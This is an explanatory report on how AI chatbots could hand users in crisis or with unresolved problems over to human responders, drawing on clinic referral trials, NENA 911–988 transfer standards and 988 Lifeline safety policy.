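# Designing warm handoffs from AI systems to human responders

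## What is a warm handoff, and what are its steps?

A warm handoff is a transfer in which one helper connects a person to a second helper, and tells the second helper why, before leaving. The practice comes from call centers and clinics, where both helpers are human. It now matters for AI chatbots such as ChatGPT because people bring them problems that a chatbot cannot settle, from a disputed bill to thoughts of suicide. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 13 and 17 million US adults use general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. When a conversation needs a human, the AI system can show the user a phone number, or it can bring in a person, called the responder, who already knows why they are needed.

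### Warm, cold and escalated

*Warm Handoff Plus How To Use the Training Toolkit*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), traces the term to customer service, where it meant a referral that made sure the customer reached someone who could provide what they needed. AHRQ's own definition is stricter. In its *Design Guide for Implementing Warm Handoffs*, two members of the health care team make the transfer in person and "in front of the patient", who can hear and correct what they say. AHRQ contrasts this with a common routine in which a medical assistant notes the patient's complaint and vital signs, leaves the room, and briefs the clinician in the hallway. The clinician may learn the same facts there, but the patient isn't present to correct mistakes. In *Warm Handoff Plus*, one practitioner describes patients interrupting with "Well, no, it is really…", after which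 the clinician can ask sharper questions instead of starting over.

On the telephone, a handoff is "warm" when both helpers are on the line. In the Nebraska Public Service Commission's *911-988 Connection Quick Start Guide*, a call taker at a 911 center, which sends police, fire and ambulance services, stays with the caller until a counselor answers from the 988 Lifeline, the US network of suicide and crisis centers. The call taker explains why the person called and hangs up only after the counselor confirms that they have the call. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA, 2025), which writes standards for 911 centers, says the purpose of passing on information is to spare callers from repeating themselves.

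The clinic and telephone senses overlap but differ. *Voices from the Field* (Scaffidi, Reuland and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that 911 and 988 practitioners developed together. It allows one counselor to keep talking with the caller while a colleague phones the other center. The caller may never hear that briefing, so AHRQ would not call the handoff warm. An AI system could brief a responder out of the user's sight or show the user the briefing first.

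A cold referral gives someone a number, link or address and leaves the contact to them. Dash, McNamara and colleagues (2025) call this signposting in *Social prescribing for suicide prevention*, and argue that people at risk of suicide need more than encouragement and contact details. For example, OpenAI offers local helplines in ChatGPT that a user can message with a single click. This removes some of the effort, but the user still has to make the contact and tell their story from the beginning. NENA's "cold" or "blind" transfer differs slightly because the caller is connected, but nobody introduces them or passes on basic information.

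Escalation is the AI system's decision that a human should be involved. It comes before a handoff but does not guarantee one, since a system can escalate and then only display a phone number. For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three triggers: the agent has stopped making progress, is too uncertain, or has reached the limit of its abilities. In a conversation about suicide, the trigger is a judgment about danger. The most serious judgment is imminent risk, which means someone is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless somebody acts.

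### A human model

The American Medical Association's *Warm Handoff Script* is a line-by-line script for a primary care clinician who works with a behavioral health specialist and whose patient has disclosed suicidal thoughts.

The clinician names the specialist, tells the patient that the specialist "would really love to be a part of this conversation", and asks whether the patient minds. If the patient agrees, the clinician phones the specialist in front of the patient and asks them to come over. The specialist comes at once, knocks, thanks them both for inviting them and asks how to help. With the patient listening, the clinician explains in one sentence that the patient keeps having intrusive thoughts that they would be better off dead. The AMA set this wording in advance so that the specialist recognizes a patient at high risk. The specialist takes over and begins an assessment, while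 the clinician stays available to arrange transport or further referrals. If those require more phone calls, the AMA advises making as many as possible in front of the patient to maintain trust.

The specialist gets only a name and a sentence, which is enough because the patient is in the room to answer questions and the clinician is still available. The invitation also presents the specialist as someone who wants to come, so the patient need not feel like an imposition. The AMA's script has no line for a patient who says no or a specialist who does not pick up, and an AI system will often encounter both. The handoff does not require a shared room. The AMA's *Suicide prevention guide to treat at-risk patients* offers the script for virtual handoffs too.

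### The steps for an AI system

With an AI system as the first helper, the same transfer breaks down into nine steps.

1. The system detects a need. The user may ask for a person, the task may exceed what the system can do, or the conversation may contain signs of danger.

2. The system tells the user what it has noticed and what it proposes to do. Scaffidi and colleagues put informing the caller first among their elements of a warm handoff.

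3. The system asks for consent. Some call centers announce a transfer and treat the caller's staying on the line as agreement. Scaffidi and colleagues refuse to call that warm, although crisis services do sometimes transfer people without consent when risk is imminent.

4. The system chooses a responder. Hospitals can half ignore this step. In The Joint Commission's *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017), the body that accredits US hospitals simply assumes that the sender has the right receiver. A chatbot's user could be in any country with any kind of problem. In the AMA script the choice in fact precedes the question, so the patient consents to a named specialist. Agreeing to "a human" is agreeing to rather less.

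5. The system sends a handoff note, the written information that the responder receives about the person and the conversation.

6. The system connects the two, for instance by opening a call or bringing the responder into the chat. Without this step the user has only a referral, however good the note.

7. The responder sends an acknowledgment, confirming that they have the information and have taken over. The Joint Commission describes a sender who releases care of the patient and a receiver who accepts it. AHRQ PSNet's *Inadequate hand-off communication* repeats the alert's short definition of a handoff: "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility". A delivered message shows transfer but not acceptance. In Nebraska the 911 center owns the call until the caller is connected with 988, and it is the 911 center that calls back if the line drops.

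8. The system withdraws. In a San Diego children's program, Schweitzer, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Developing an innovative pediatric integrated mental health care program*, describe physicians who bring the therapist and family together, go over the history, share their own assessment, and only then may leave the room. For patients at severe or imminent risk, the AMA's *Suicide Prevention How-To Guide* calls for an observer until the behavioral health clinician has taken over their care.

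9. The system follows up. NENA wants 988 centers to check later that the person is safe, that the plan they made is working, and that nothing has kept them from other services. An AI system could at least ask, in the next conversation, whether the user reached anyone.

The order of the steps can vary, and a system may need to return to an earlier one. If a responder doesn't acknowledge the handoff, the system has to choose another, and it remains the user's only helper until someone acknowledges.

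### Who can receive the person

A crisis counselor can listen, assess how safe the person is, connect them to local services, and work out a safety plan with them that lists things like warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. According to the AMA's guide, everyone who answers the 988 Lifeline has had at least 40 hours of training, though not all are mental health professionals. When a counselor judges that only an emergency response will do, they request one from a 911 center.

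911 dispatchers assess the incident, gather information for the crews and send first responders, and their systems usually show where an emergency call is coming from. They can send responders even if the person has not agreed, which is an involuntary emergency intervention. However, *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that some people with experience of suicidal crisis avoid helplines altogether if a call could end in an involuntary psychiatric hold.

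Clinicians offer continuing care, which emergency services do not. A behavioral health clinician can assess the patient further, provide therapy if licensed, and change the treatment plan together with the patient's physician. Many users already have such a clinician. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had turned to a chatbot for emotional support, and most were already receiving clinical care. So the right responder may well exist without the chatbot having any link to them.

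A support agent works for the business whose AI the customer is using. Support agents can do things the business has not authorized the AI to do, such as approve a refund or restore a locked account. They are the usual responders in commerce but are poorly suited to a suicidal crisis, because few have any training for one.

A trusted contact is a friend, relative or carer whom the user has named in advance. They know the user and can phone, visit or stay the night, but they may be untrained or asleep. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one version, in which the contact must first accept an invitation. If a serious safety concern arises later, the contact receives a brief message that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, with encouragement to check in but no transcript. This falls between a cold referral and a full warm handoff because the contact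 learns why they are needed, but OpenAI does not put them in touch with the user or describe a step in which they confirm that they have taken over.

At OpenAI, trained staff review the situation after automated systems flag it and decide whether to send the alert, with a target of under an hour. They can stop a false alarm, but they see only the conversation and don't talk to the user. While the case is under review, the user still has nobody to talk to except the chatbot.

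### What changes when the first helper is an AI

Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether a chatbot is capable of a warm handoff. The most basic obstacle is that it may have no way to reach a responder. In early 2026 they knew of no company that passed cases of self-harm or suicide to direct human support. By contrast, the clinician the AMA describes can phone a colleague who has agreed to come, and Nebraska's 911 centers have a non-public direct line to 988. But NENA noted in 2025 that text sessions could not be transferred between 911 and 988, and most chatbot conversations are text.

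Some researchers want chatbots to do more to help users reach a human. Kaveladze and colleagues, several of them Microsoft employees, want the chatbot to stay engaged before and during a referral, for example by letting users practice a call to a crisis line. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed people who had used AI in a mental health crisis and found no evidence that respondents went on to contact helplines, even when the AI recommended one. They propose that chatbots help users choose a specific person, rehearse what to say and plan how to make contact. This approach is sensible, and a company can build it without anyone else's cooperation. However, the user still has to make the contact, and the researchers accept that the approach may not suit someone who needs immediate escalation.

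An AI system also holds a full transcript. It can forward every word, including much that the user would never have told the responder, whereas a physician speaking to a colleague selects from what they remember. Scaffidi and colleagues ask the first helper to share only pertinent information, and an AI system has to be deliberately designed to do this. Even a full transcript could lack the information the responder most needs. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, nothing signals future risk more reliably than past suicide attempts and self-injury, but an AI system usually can't see the user's medical history.

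A physician can see the patient, but an AI system often has no verified name or location for the user. NENA's list of what a 988 center should tell a 911 center begins with the address of the emergency and the caller's phone number, and a chatbot may have neither. The name and age on an account may be invented.

Finally, the user may have chosen the AI because it is not a person. Varadarajan and colleagues' participants most often said they turned to AI because they did not want to burden others. Those with more severe conditions were also less likely to prefer crisis escalation, so the people closest to danger were the least inclined to want a handoff. The participants came from an online research panel and had all used AI for support, so the result may not apply to people who never have, but people who use AI for support are the ones a chatbot would hand over. AHRQ warns that even in a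 clinic some patients with depression or anxiety may be uncomfortable with a warm handoff, and it leaves the decision to staff who know the patient. A chatbot may know the user only from the conversation. The AMA's opening line, about a specialist who would love to join, addresses the fear of being a burden, but an AI system can honestly use a line like that only if a responder has already agreed to come.

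## Do warm handoffs get more people to help than a phone number does?

Randomized trials in clinics show that people are much more likely to reach a service if it contacts them than if they have to contact it. It is less clear that a personal introduction, which is what makes a handoff warm, adds much more. Some studies find that an introduction gets more people to a first conversation. Others find that it doesn't affect whether people attend a later appointment, and a trial that followed hospitalized smokers for six months found that it didn't help more of them quit. This evidence comes from clinics and hospitals, where the first helper is human and few patients are in crisis, so how well it applies to chatbots depends on why handoffs work.

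### When the service makes the first call

The strongest evidence concerns smoking. US states run quitlines, which counsel people by phone who want to quit, and clinics often just give patients the number. *Ask-Advise-Connect* (Vidrine, Shete and colleagues, 2013) compared that cold referral with having the quitline call the patient, in ten Houston family practices. Staff in every practice recorded whether each patient smoked and briefly advised smokers to quit. In five practices, chosen at random, staff then offered smokers a referral card and encouraged them to call. In the other five, staff asked smokers for permission to connect them and each day sent the quitline the names and phone numbers of those who agreed. The quitline called them within 48 hours.

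Of all the smokers staff identified, 7.8% enrolled in treatment where the quitline called the patient and 0.6% where the patient had to call. *Efficacy of Ask Advise Connect in a Safety Net Healthcare System* (2013) reports a second trial with the same design in ten Houston clinics that serve poorer patients. The gap there was wider, at 14.7% against 0.5%.

Nobody introduced the patient, and the quitline received little more than a name and a number, so this was a direct referral rather than a warm handoff. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs* (Ruiz Escobar, Pathak and Blanchard, 2021) uses that term in its review of 35 studies of health care programs that ask patients about needs such as food and housing and then refer them for help. In a randomized trial in Seattle, 41% of children from low-income families connected with Head Start, an early-education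 program, after a direct referral, compared with 18% after a cold one. In Colorado, the connection rate for a program that helps families apply for food assistance rose from 5% to 75% when it changed from cold to direct referral.

The Colorado figure needs some caution because it compares the program with its own past, and other changes may have contributed. Contact with the program also didn't usually lead to benefits, as only 100 of the 1,586 patients it referred enrolled in federal food assistance. Ruiz Escobar and colleagues rated nearly all of the 35 studies at high risk of bias and drew no definite conclusions from them.

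Direct referral also fails to enroll most people. Even in the better Houston result, 85% of smokers did not enroll. In a Pennsylvania program, 32 of 122 families short of food agreed to a direct referral, and one enrolled in food assistance. The Houston team later acknowledged in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Automated Smoking Treatment for People With HIV* that phone counseling by a human has limited appeal, which may also be true for people who chose a chatbot.

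Some cold referrals do better than a quitline card. In one Boston study in the review, 63% of families' referrals led to contact with the agency. Those families may have reported a problem they wanted solved, whereas many of the Houston smokers had only answered a routine question.

### What an introduction adds

A trial in two large Kansas hospitals compared a warm handoff with a direct referral to a tobacco quitline. Its protocol, *Using “warm handoffs” to link hospitalized smokers with tobacco treatment after discharge*, limited the trial to smokers who wanted to stay off cigarettes after going home. In the warm handoff group, hospital staff called the quitline from the bedside and handed the patient the phone. In the referral group, staff faxed the patient's details to the quitline, which was to call after discharge.

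Nearly everyone in the bedside group enrolled (99.6%), against 59.6% of the fax group, as one would expect when patients could enroll on the call that staff had just placed. But six months later, tests confirmed that 25.4% of the bedside group and 25.3% of the fax group were not smoking, so the extra enrollments did not lead to more quitting. Perhaps the patients whom only a bedside call could enroll were the least likely to use the counseling. Or perhaps those who wanted to quit found other ways to do it, since more of the fax group reported taking cessation medication after discharge. The handoff is an excellent choice for a service that wants people to have one conversation soon, but if the goal is for them to be better off in six months, its only advantage in this trial was that it cost the hospitals less.

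Fountaine, Iyar and Lutes (2023), in *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, tested an introduction by video. They asked 560 undergraduates in Canada to imagine a telehealth appointment with their doctor, and showed each of them one of three clips at random:

- a warm handoff, in which the doctor introduced a mental health provider from the same clinic during the appointment
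- a same-clinic referral, in which the doctor scheduled a later appointment with that provider
- an outside referral, in which a doctor at a standard clinic referred them to an outpatient mental health service

The students then rated how likely they would be to accept the referral and to continue with treatment. Compared with the outside referral, the warm handoff had an odds ratio of 1.42 for accepting and 1.87 for continuing, where 1 means no difference. For example, if 75% of people would accept an outside referral, an odds ratio of 1.42 means about 81% would accept a warm handoff.

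The students only stated their intentions, and none had to attend an appointment. The warm handoff also differed from the outside referral in two ways, because it included an introduction and took place in a clinic with its own mental health staff. Compared with the outside referral, the same-clinic referral had odds ratios of 1.11 for accepting, which was not statistically significant, and 1.34 for continuing, so some of the benefit probably came from the kind of clinic. Fountaine and colleagues did not directly compare the warm handoff with the same-clinic referral, but dividing one set of odds ratios by the other suggests odds ratios for the introduction itself of roughly 1.3 for accepting and 1.4 for continuing.

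Ruiz Escobar and colleagues found two randomized trials that compared warm handoffs with cold referrals and measured real outcomes. They use "warm handoff" broadly, to mean that an on-site worker helps the patient connect with outside services. In the larger trial, at two safety-net hospitals in the San Francisco area, the average number of unmet needs over four months fell by 0.39 among families with such a worker and rose by 0.22 among families who only received information. In the other trial, of 43 people with diabetes in San Antonio, blood sugar fell further in the warm handoff group, but those patients also received about eight allotments of food and two or three home visits each. Both trials support having someone stay and help, but they can't show what an introduction achieves if the first helper then leaves.

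An introduction may also connect a person with the next helper without making them much more likely to use other services. The review includes a study in six primary care clinics that asked women about violence by a partner. When clinics offered an on-site advocate as well as a list of services, 33% of women connected with the advocate, against 4% in the comparison group. Similar shares of the two groups (21% and 17%) went on to use the listed services.

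### Turning up for the appointment

Many handoffs lead to an appointment on another day, and the evidence conflicts on whether warm handoffs help in these cases. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a favorable systematic review, *Warm Handoffs for Improving Client Receipt of Services* (2021), which they say found greater engagement in services. They also cite a pediatric study in which attendance at first mental health appointments rose from 51% to 78%, a rise they link to warm handoffs.

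Summaries of that pediatric study describe a different change. According to NEJM Journal Watch, an adolescent clinic created an electronic referral order, and a social worker collected the referrals weekly and connected patients to providers. *Improving access to mental health services through electronic referral and follow-up* (Dinh and Carr, 2018) likewise associates the better attendance with the electronic system and the social worker's follow-up. The result is encouraging, but it is better evidence for having someone follow up on referrals than for introductions. A second pediatric study that Schweitzer and colleagues cite did associate warm handoffs with fewer missed appointments, but also with a shorter wait for the first visit, which could explain the better attendance.

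*Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care* (2025) describes a shorter version of a warm handoff. A member of the psychology team briefly met patients who could not stay for an extra appointment and scheduled one for later. The study covered 171 patients, and its conference abstract concludes that such a meeting can improve engagement. However, the study relied on clinic staff to tell the psychology team about referrals, so patients who got an introduction may have differed from those who did not.

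*Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (Pace, Gergen-Barnett and colleagues, 2018) found no benefit in a much larger group. It examined the records of 2,690 patients whom primary care clinicians at Boston Medical Center had referred to mental health clinicians in the same program. About a fifth had a warm handoff, and about 41% of those patients attended their first appointment, almost exactly the rate for the whole group. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, waiting time and other differences, the odds ratio was 0.96. In Fountaine and colleagues' study, 79% of students had said they would accept a referral. The two groups have little in common, but the gap is a reason not to assume that people who say they would accept a referral will attend.

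Pace and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Doctors may have saved warm handoffs for the patients they thought least likely to come, which would hide a real benefit. Or the handoffs may have been poor, since clinicians in a busy hospital don't always have time to build rapport or explain the program. It isn't possible to tell from records which is right, and they call for a prospective study.

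*Depression Treatment Uptake in Integrated Primary Care* (Horevitz, Organista and Arean, 2015) provides evidence for the second explanation. The researchers reviewed the charts of 431 Latino patients whom a clinic in Napa, California, had referred for depression treatment. Overall, 51% of patients with a warm handoff attended within two months, against 54% of those with an ordinary referral. The handoff made no difference for Spanish speakers (odds ratio 1.06), but English-speaking Latinos were less likely to attend after one (0.27). The size of the effect on English speakers is very uncertain, because there were only 82 of them and the handoffs were not assigned at random. Schweitzer and colleagues mistakenly cite this study as showing that warm handoffs work less well for Spanish speakers.

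Horevitz and colleagues then interviewed 16 of the patients, nine of whom had received a warm handoff. Five of the nine described it as neutral or negative, so patients can evidently feel passed along even when the chart records a warm handoff. Those handed over by a medical assistant tended to be frustrated or confused, and unsure why their doctor had not discussed the depression with them. The other four, whose doctors had talked about the depression and explained clearly how the program could help, found the handoff reassuring.

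Getting more people through one step may also do nothing to get more of them through the next. MDedge's *Telereferrals improved mental health referral follow-through* covers a Los Angeles trial that aimed to help children complete the screening visit at a community mental health clinic after their primary care clinic referred them. Follow-through improved, but among 213 children whose later care the researchers checked, 80% of the intervention group and 84% of the control group went on to a mental health visit.

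### Why handoffs might work, and what an AI could copy

A warm handoff changes several things at once, and few of the studies separate them.

The best-supported explanation is that a warm handoff leaves the person with less to do. In the Houston trials, the main difference between the two groups was who had to make the call, and that difference multiplied enrollment by at least thirteen. With permission, an AI system could send a user's phone number to a service that calls back, or bring a responder into the chat, much as the Kansas staff handed patients a phone. This would require a service willing to take part, and in a crisis the call would have to come within minutes rather than 48 hours. The AI would not need a relationship with the user or much information about them. A helpline number in a chat window is closer to the Houston card, even if the user can call it with one tap. The card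 results fit Ajmani and colleagues' survey, which found no sign that people contacted the helplines an AI recommended.

Reducing effort may matter most for people in distress, because a design that depends on the user's initiative will tend to lose those who most need help. *Getting them through the door* (2025), an article about training for parents of children with behavior problems, cites research in which more distressed patients were less likely to attend a first session after screening.

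There is also good evidence for acting quickly. Among Pace and colleagues' patients, 82% attended when the appointment was on the day of the referral, 40% when it was within 30 days, and 29% when it was later. Some of this difference must be convenience, because same-day patients are already in the building. A missed appointment also isn't always a failure of the referral. According to the article on parent training, some families no longer feel they need help by the time their turn comes. Still, a chatbot can start a handoff faster than a clinic can, because it is available at any hour, as soon as someone describes a problem. Whether anyone answers depends on staffing, however much the AI improves. *Formative evaluation prior to implementation of a brief treatment* (Valentine, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) reports that therapists at a large safety-net hospital in New England kept half of their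 time unscheduled to allow for warm handoffs.

Clinicians tend to think warm handoffs work because someone the patient trusts makes the introduction, which is the hardest feature for a chatbot to copy. Of the seven patients who told Horevitz and colleagues about a close, trusting relationship with their doctor, six attended. Some users trust a chatbot, but it usually has no information about the particular counselor who will answer, whereas a doctor can vouch for a colleague from experience. A chatbot can still explain the service, and in the same interviews, patients' attitudes to treatment improved when the program was carefully described in a way that fitted their own view of what was wrong, whichever kind of referral they had received. For example, someone who thinks losing a job caused their depression wants to hear that the service can help with that. After a user has described their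 whole situation, a chatbot is well placed to tell them this, provided that its description of the service is correct.

Passing on information is the easiest part of a warm handoff for an AI, and it has the least evidence of connecting more people with help. The Houston quitline knew little more than people's names and numbers when it called them, and enrollment still rose. An accurate briefing may improve the conversation, but none of these studies measured its effect separately.

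Some of the apparent benefit may come from who gets the handoff. When staff choose, handoffs can look more or less effective depending on whether they pick willing or reluctant patients. Selection also affects cold referrals. In the ISRCTN registration for one of the Houston trials, the researchers predicted that smokers who called the quitline themselves would be more motivated, but that connecting patients would work better overall because it would reach far more of them. Counting only the people who reached the quitline could therefore have made the card look more effective than it was. Vidrine and colleagues avoided this by counting every smoker whom staff identified, including those who refused a connection.

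A chatbot company should do the same, and count every user the system decided needed a human, not just those who accepted the offer. Where nobody is at imminent risk, it could also randomly assign users to a phone number, a callback or a live introduction, and ask a few weeks later whether they had got help.

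## How do crisis lines and emergency services hand a person over?

Crisis lines and emergency services don't share a building or an employer, as helpers in a clinic usually do, so they have had to agree on what each tells the other. In the US, the most detailed rules are in NENA's 2025 standard, which people from 911 centers and the 988 Lifeline began writing together in 2021. The standard is voluntary. It uses "must" or "shall" for absolute requirements and "should" for recommendations, which a center needs a good reason not to follow. Most of its rules on handoffs are recommendations.

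Practitioners told Scaffidi and colleagues that some agencies follow NENA's standards while others have no policy on which calls to transfer. But 988 centers also have to meet the requirements in their network's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which cover what a counselor does before calling 911 and what the center does afterwards.

### When a 988 center needs 911

A 988 counselor asks for emergency services when a suicide attempt is in progress, or when risk is imminent and the counselor and the person cannot agree on a less invasive plan. A supervisor must be available at all hours to help with that decision, and the 988 Lifeline prefers that counselors get a supervisor's approval before anyone calls 911. Under 2% of 988 calls go on to 911, according to Scaffidi and colleagues.

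The counselor generally keeps talking to the person, rather than transferring the call, while a supervisor or another colleague phones the 911 center. A former clinical director at a crisis center in Washington state told Scaffidi and colleagues that counselors use this time to plan for safety and reduce the danger. The person also still has someone to talk to if the 911 center's line is busy.

The colleague first has to find the right 911 center out of more than 5,000. Dialing 911 works only if the 988 center is in the same 911 service area as the person. Otherwise the colleague looks up an administrative number in a commercial database, which NENA says is neither complete nor accurate. Calls to these numbers don't show the dispatcher a location, so the colleague has to say everything aloud. If they reach the wrong center, NENA's older *Suicide/Crisis Line Interoperability Standard* (2022)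 says that center should help find the right one and, where possible, make a warm transfer.

The 2025 standard allows the counselor to transfer the call itself if the person is willing and able to tell 911 where they are. It recommends a transfer when the caller is a third party, such as a worried friend, who can then answer the dispatcher's questions directly.

NENA strongly discourages cold transfers, but it makes one exception that comes close to a cold referral. A counselor can ask a caller with an unrelated emergency, such as a heart attack, to hang up and dial 911 if that is safe. A direct call gives the dispatcher the caller's location sooner than a counselor could.

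Chats and texts need a different procedure because 988 and 911 centers may have no way to transfer them to each other. If risk is imminent, the 988 center must contact the 911 center and relay the information, and the 911 center must confirm receipt. These are among the few absolute requirements in the handoff rules. NENA also strongly recommends that whoever is in contact with the person stay in contact.

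### What the 988 center passes on

The 2025 standard recommends that a 988 center share eleven items of information when it asks for help with an attempt in progress or an imminent risk. It does not explain each item, but the 2022 standard gives reasons for several, and the reasons for the others are fairly easy to infer.

| What the 988 center should share | Why the 911 center needs it |
|---|---|
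| Any known part of the address of the emergency | Crews need somewhere to go, and even a town shows which 911 center should respond |
| The person's phone number | The 911 center can ask the phone company for a location, search its records of earlier calls, or phone the person |
| The 988 center's own ten-digit call-back number | A dispatcher who simply dialed 988 might reach a different center |
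| Any known part of the person's name | It helps the dispatcher search records and helps crews find the right person |
| The counselor's name or ID number | A dispatcher with more questions can ask for someone who knows the case |
| The name of any third party who raised the alarm | The dispatcher knows that the account is secondhand and whom to ask about it |
| The specific reasons for judging the risk imminent, such as a plan, a timeline or actions already taken | The dispatcher has to decide how fast to respond and whom to send |
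| For chats, the IP address and contact details for the internet provider's legal department | In an emergency the provider will identify a customer to a 911 center, but not to a crisis line |
| A tracking or reference number for the contact, if there is one | Both centers can refer to the same case later |
| Anything that affects responders' safety or could improve the response | Crews may encounter weapons or other people at the scene |
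| Whether the person agrees to the involvement of 911 | Crews know whether the person is expecting them |

The 2022 standard adds that the IP address should come with the date and time of the chat, which the internet provider may ask for before it identifies the customer. The crisis line must also say where each identifying detail came from. An address the person gave during the call is different from one a counselor found in an online phone directory, which may be out of date.

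Most items on the list help crews find the person or help the two centers reach each other. It does not include a transcript, a diagnosis or a life story. Phrases like "any part known" allow for gaps, because a 988 center may have little to pass on. According to the 988 Lifeline (2025), people do not have to give a name, age or any other identifying information to get help. NENA warned 911 centers in 2022 that crisis lines also have no way to check what people tell them.

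### From 911 to 988

The 2025 standard also suggests that 911 centers transfer people to 988 if they are in emotional distress but don't need emergency services, want a referral, or need a mobile crisis team (mental health workers sent instead of police). It also includes people who would like to talk to a counselor while they wait for an ambulance or the police, so 911 may still be involved after the handoff.

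A sample procedure in the standard sorts callers into four levels. Callers at the lowest level are referred to 988 or a local partner, and crews are sent without delay to those at the highest. Local policy determines the response for the two levels in between.

Before the transfer, the dispatcher "shall" tell the caller about 988 and gain their consent. This is stricter than the rule for a 988 center, which can involve 911 without consent as a last resort. The difference makes sense, since a caller who declines to talk to a counselor should not be in immediate danger. The dispatcher should then give the counselor:

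- the 911 center's name and call-back number
- the incident number
- a description of the situation
- the person's name, phone number and location
- anything else known about safety at the scene, the location or other critical matters

The location helps the counselor find local services. If the counselor later needs an ambulance, the 911 center can use the incident number to retrieve the caller's details and location. The list leaves out reasons for judging risk imminent because callers at imminent risk should normally stay with 911. It also leaves out consent because the dispatcher should already have it.

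The dispatcher should also say whether crews are on their way and whether the dispatcher will stay on the line. After sharing everything relevant, the dispatcher should leave the call. A center may provide a set closing phrase so that the counselor knows exactly when the dispatcher is leaving.

When one modern 911 center transfers a call to another, it can also send a data file with everything it knows about the incident. 988 counselors generally share information only as needed, and mostly by speaking. NENA attributes this difference to what callers expect. 988 emphasizes confidentiality and informed consent, whereas people who call 911 understand that the service will use their information to send help.

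Local equipment can make these transfers easier or prevent them. Scaffidi and colleagues describe a Colorado system in which 911 call takers had a one-touch button for the crisis center. Counselors could see that the call came from 911, so they repeated fewer questions, and they could move it ahead of others in the queue. In Tulsa, a 911 call taker walks over to a clinician in the same room and asks them to phone the caller back. In some places, callers have to hang up and dial the other number, and the first center cannot tell whether they got through.

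### California's shorter version

Cal OES's *9-1-1/9-8-8 Transfer Recommendations*, from California's emergency services office, shows what a state may keep from such a standard. The document calls its recommendations preliminary and leaves the details to local agreements. It has one list for both directions:

- the name and agency of whoever is making the transfer
- the caller's name, if available
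- the caller's address or, failing that, their location
- the caller's phone number
- the incident number, when available
- the reason for the transfer
- other safety information, such as weapons, threats of violence, or alcohol or drug use

A tired dispatcher is more likely to remember seven items than eleven. But the shorter list omits whether the person agrees, which matters because it is one of the few facts about the person's wishes that crews could have before they arrive. The list also includes nothing specific to chats.

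California's rules are also looser. A dispatcher tells callers they are being transferred to a counselor and advises them to stay on the line, but the rules do not mention asking for consent. This is close to the "passive consent" that Scaffidi and colleagues reject. The dispatcher may attempt a warm handoff to 988 "when feasible", whereas a 988 counselor who transfers someone to 911 stays on the line, announces the transfer and gives the necessary information.

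Cal OES sensibly adds that the dispatcher should tell the caller they can call, text or chat with 988 directly if the line drops. Saying so takes a few seconds and gives the caller a way to reach help if the handoff fails.

### Finding out whether help arrived

The 988 Lifeline's policy requires a second confirmation after a 911 center confirms that it has received the information, because the 988 center still does not know whether anyone has found the person. Whenever a 988 center has asked for police, fire or ambulance services, it must confirm that they made contact with the person. The same applies to a mobile crisis team if the person did not agree to the visit or is still at imminent risk.

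A supplemental guide to the 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* suggests several ways for a crisis center to confirm that help has reached the person. The simplest is for the counselor to stay on the line until they can tell that the crew has arrived. If the call has ended, the center can phone the 911 center with the incident number, or ask the emergency room, the mobile team or the person's clinician. It can also contact the person directly, or a friend or relative who took responsibility for their safety.

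If the crew did not reach the person, the guide suggests that the center contact the person again to reassess the risk, or ask a friend, relative or clinician to check on them. The center can also give the person's details to a mobile crisis team, or ask the police to keep checking until someone confirms that the person is safe.

After transferring a case to 911, a 988 center may struggle to learn what happened. Under NENA's 2022 standard, the 911 center should give the crisis line an incident number and a non-emergency number to call for the outcome. On reasonable request, it should then disclose whether crews found the person and whether they took them anywhere. If the person went to a hospital, the crisis line can brief the staff there about the risk, which amounts to another handoff. Scaffidi and colleagues report that, in practice, 988 centers cannot find out what happened in many of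 the cases they transfer, and sometimes can only call back and ask. When a 911 center refuses to share the outcome, the 988 center has to document that it tried to find out.

After the center checks whether emergency services arrived, a supervisor reviews whether it should have asked 911 to send them. The supervisor reviews every such case, ideally within 72 hours and with the counselor present. The 988 Lifeline's review form covers whether the counselor tried to obtain consent and had exhausted the other options.

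### Agreements between centers

These procedures work better if the two organizations have settled the details in advance. In one of NENA's practice scenarios, a caller becomes less and less alert, refuses to give a location and then hangs up. The scenario is headed "Who calls back?", and NENA leaves the answer to the centers taking part.

The 988 Lifeline's policy requires each center to have a formal relationship with its nearest 911 center and with any mobile crisis team in its area, or to document its attempts to form one. This usually means a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on who does what. NENA's sample memorandum defines imminent risk, lists the information to pass on, and calls for a plan in case the other center's line is busy or the wait is too long. It also requires both centers to keep the information they receive confidential and use it only to resolve the incident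 and serve people's health and safety, and it lets either side withdraw with 90 days' notice.

SAMHSA's *988 & 911* (2025), a toolkit from the federal agency that oversees 988, recommends such memoranda as a first step before a binding contract, which can also divide liability and require insurance. Experts cited in the toolkit name fear of legal liability as the first obstacle to cooperation, although the toolkit finds few cases in which coordination between 988 and 911 led to a bad legal outcome. SAMHSA adds that centers can build trust by telling each other how transferred calls ended, so this may also make the next handoff easier.

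### What an AI service could follow today

An AI system can follow some of these rules without anyone else's cooperation. It can inform the user, ask for consent and keep talking while the user waits. It can also adopt California's precaution and tell users how to reach 988 if a connection fails.

The system could fill in much of NENA's list as well. It has the user's own words about any plan or timeline, and the company that runs it will often have an IP address with a date and time. The system can also label each detail with its source, as the 2022 standard requires of crisis lines. These labels matter even more for an AI, because its note could mix what the user typed with an old account detail or the model's guess.

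NENA's exception for unrelated emergencies is worth copying too. If a user describes a medical emergency and can safely make a call, the system should tell them to dial 911 at once. A direct call would be better than a warm handoff that took ten minutes to arrange, and the user's own phone can give the dispatcher a location that the AI service may not have.

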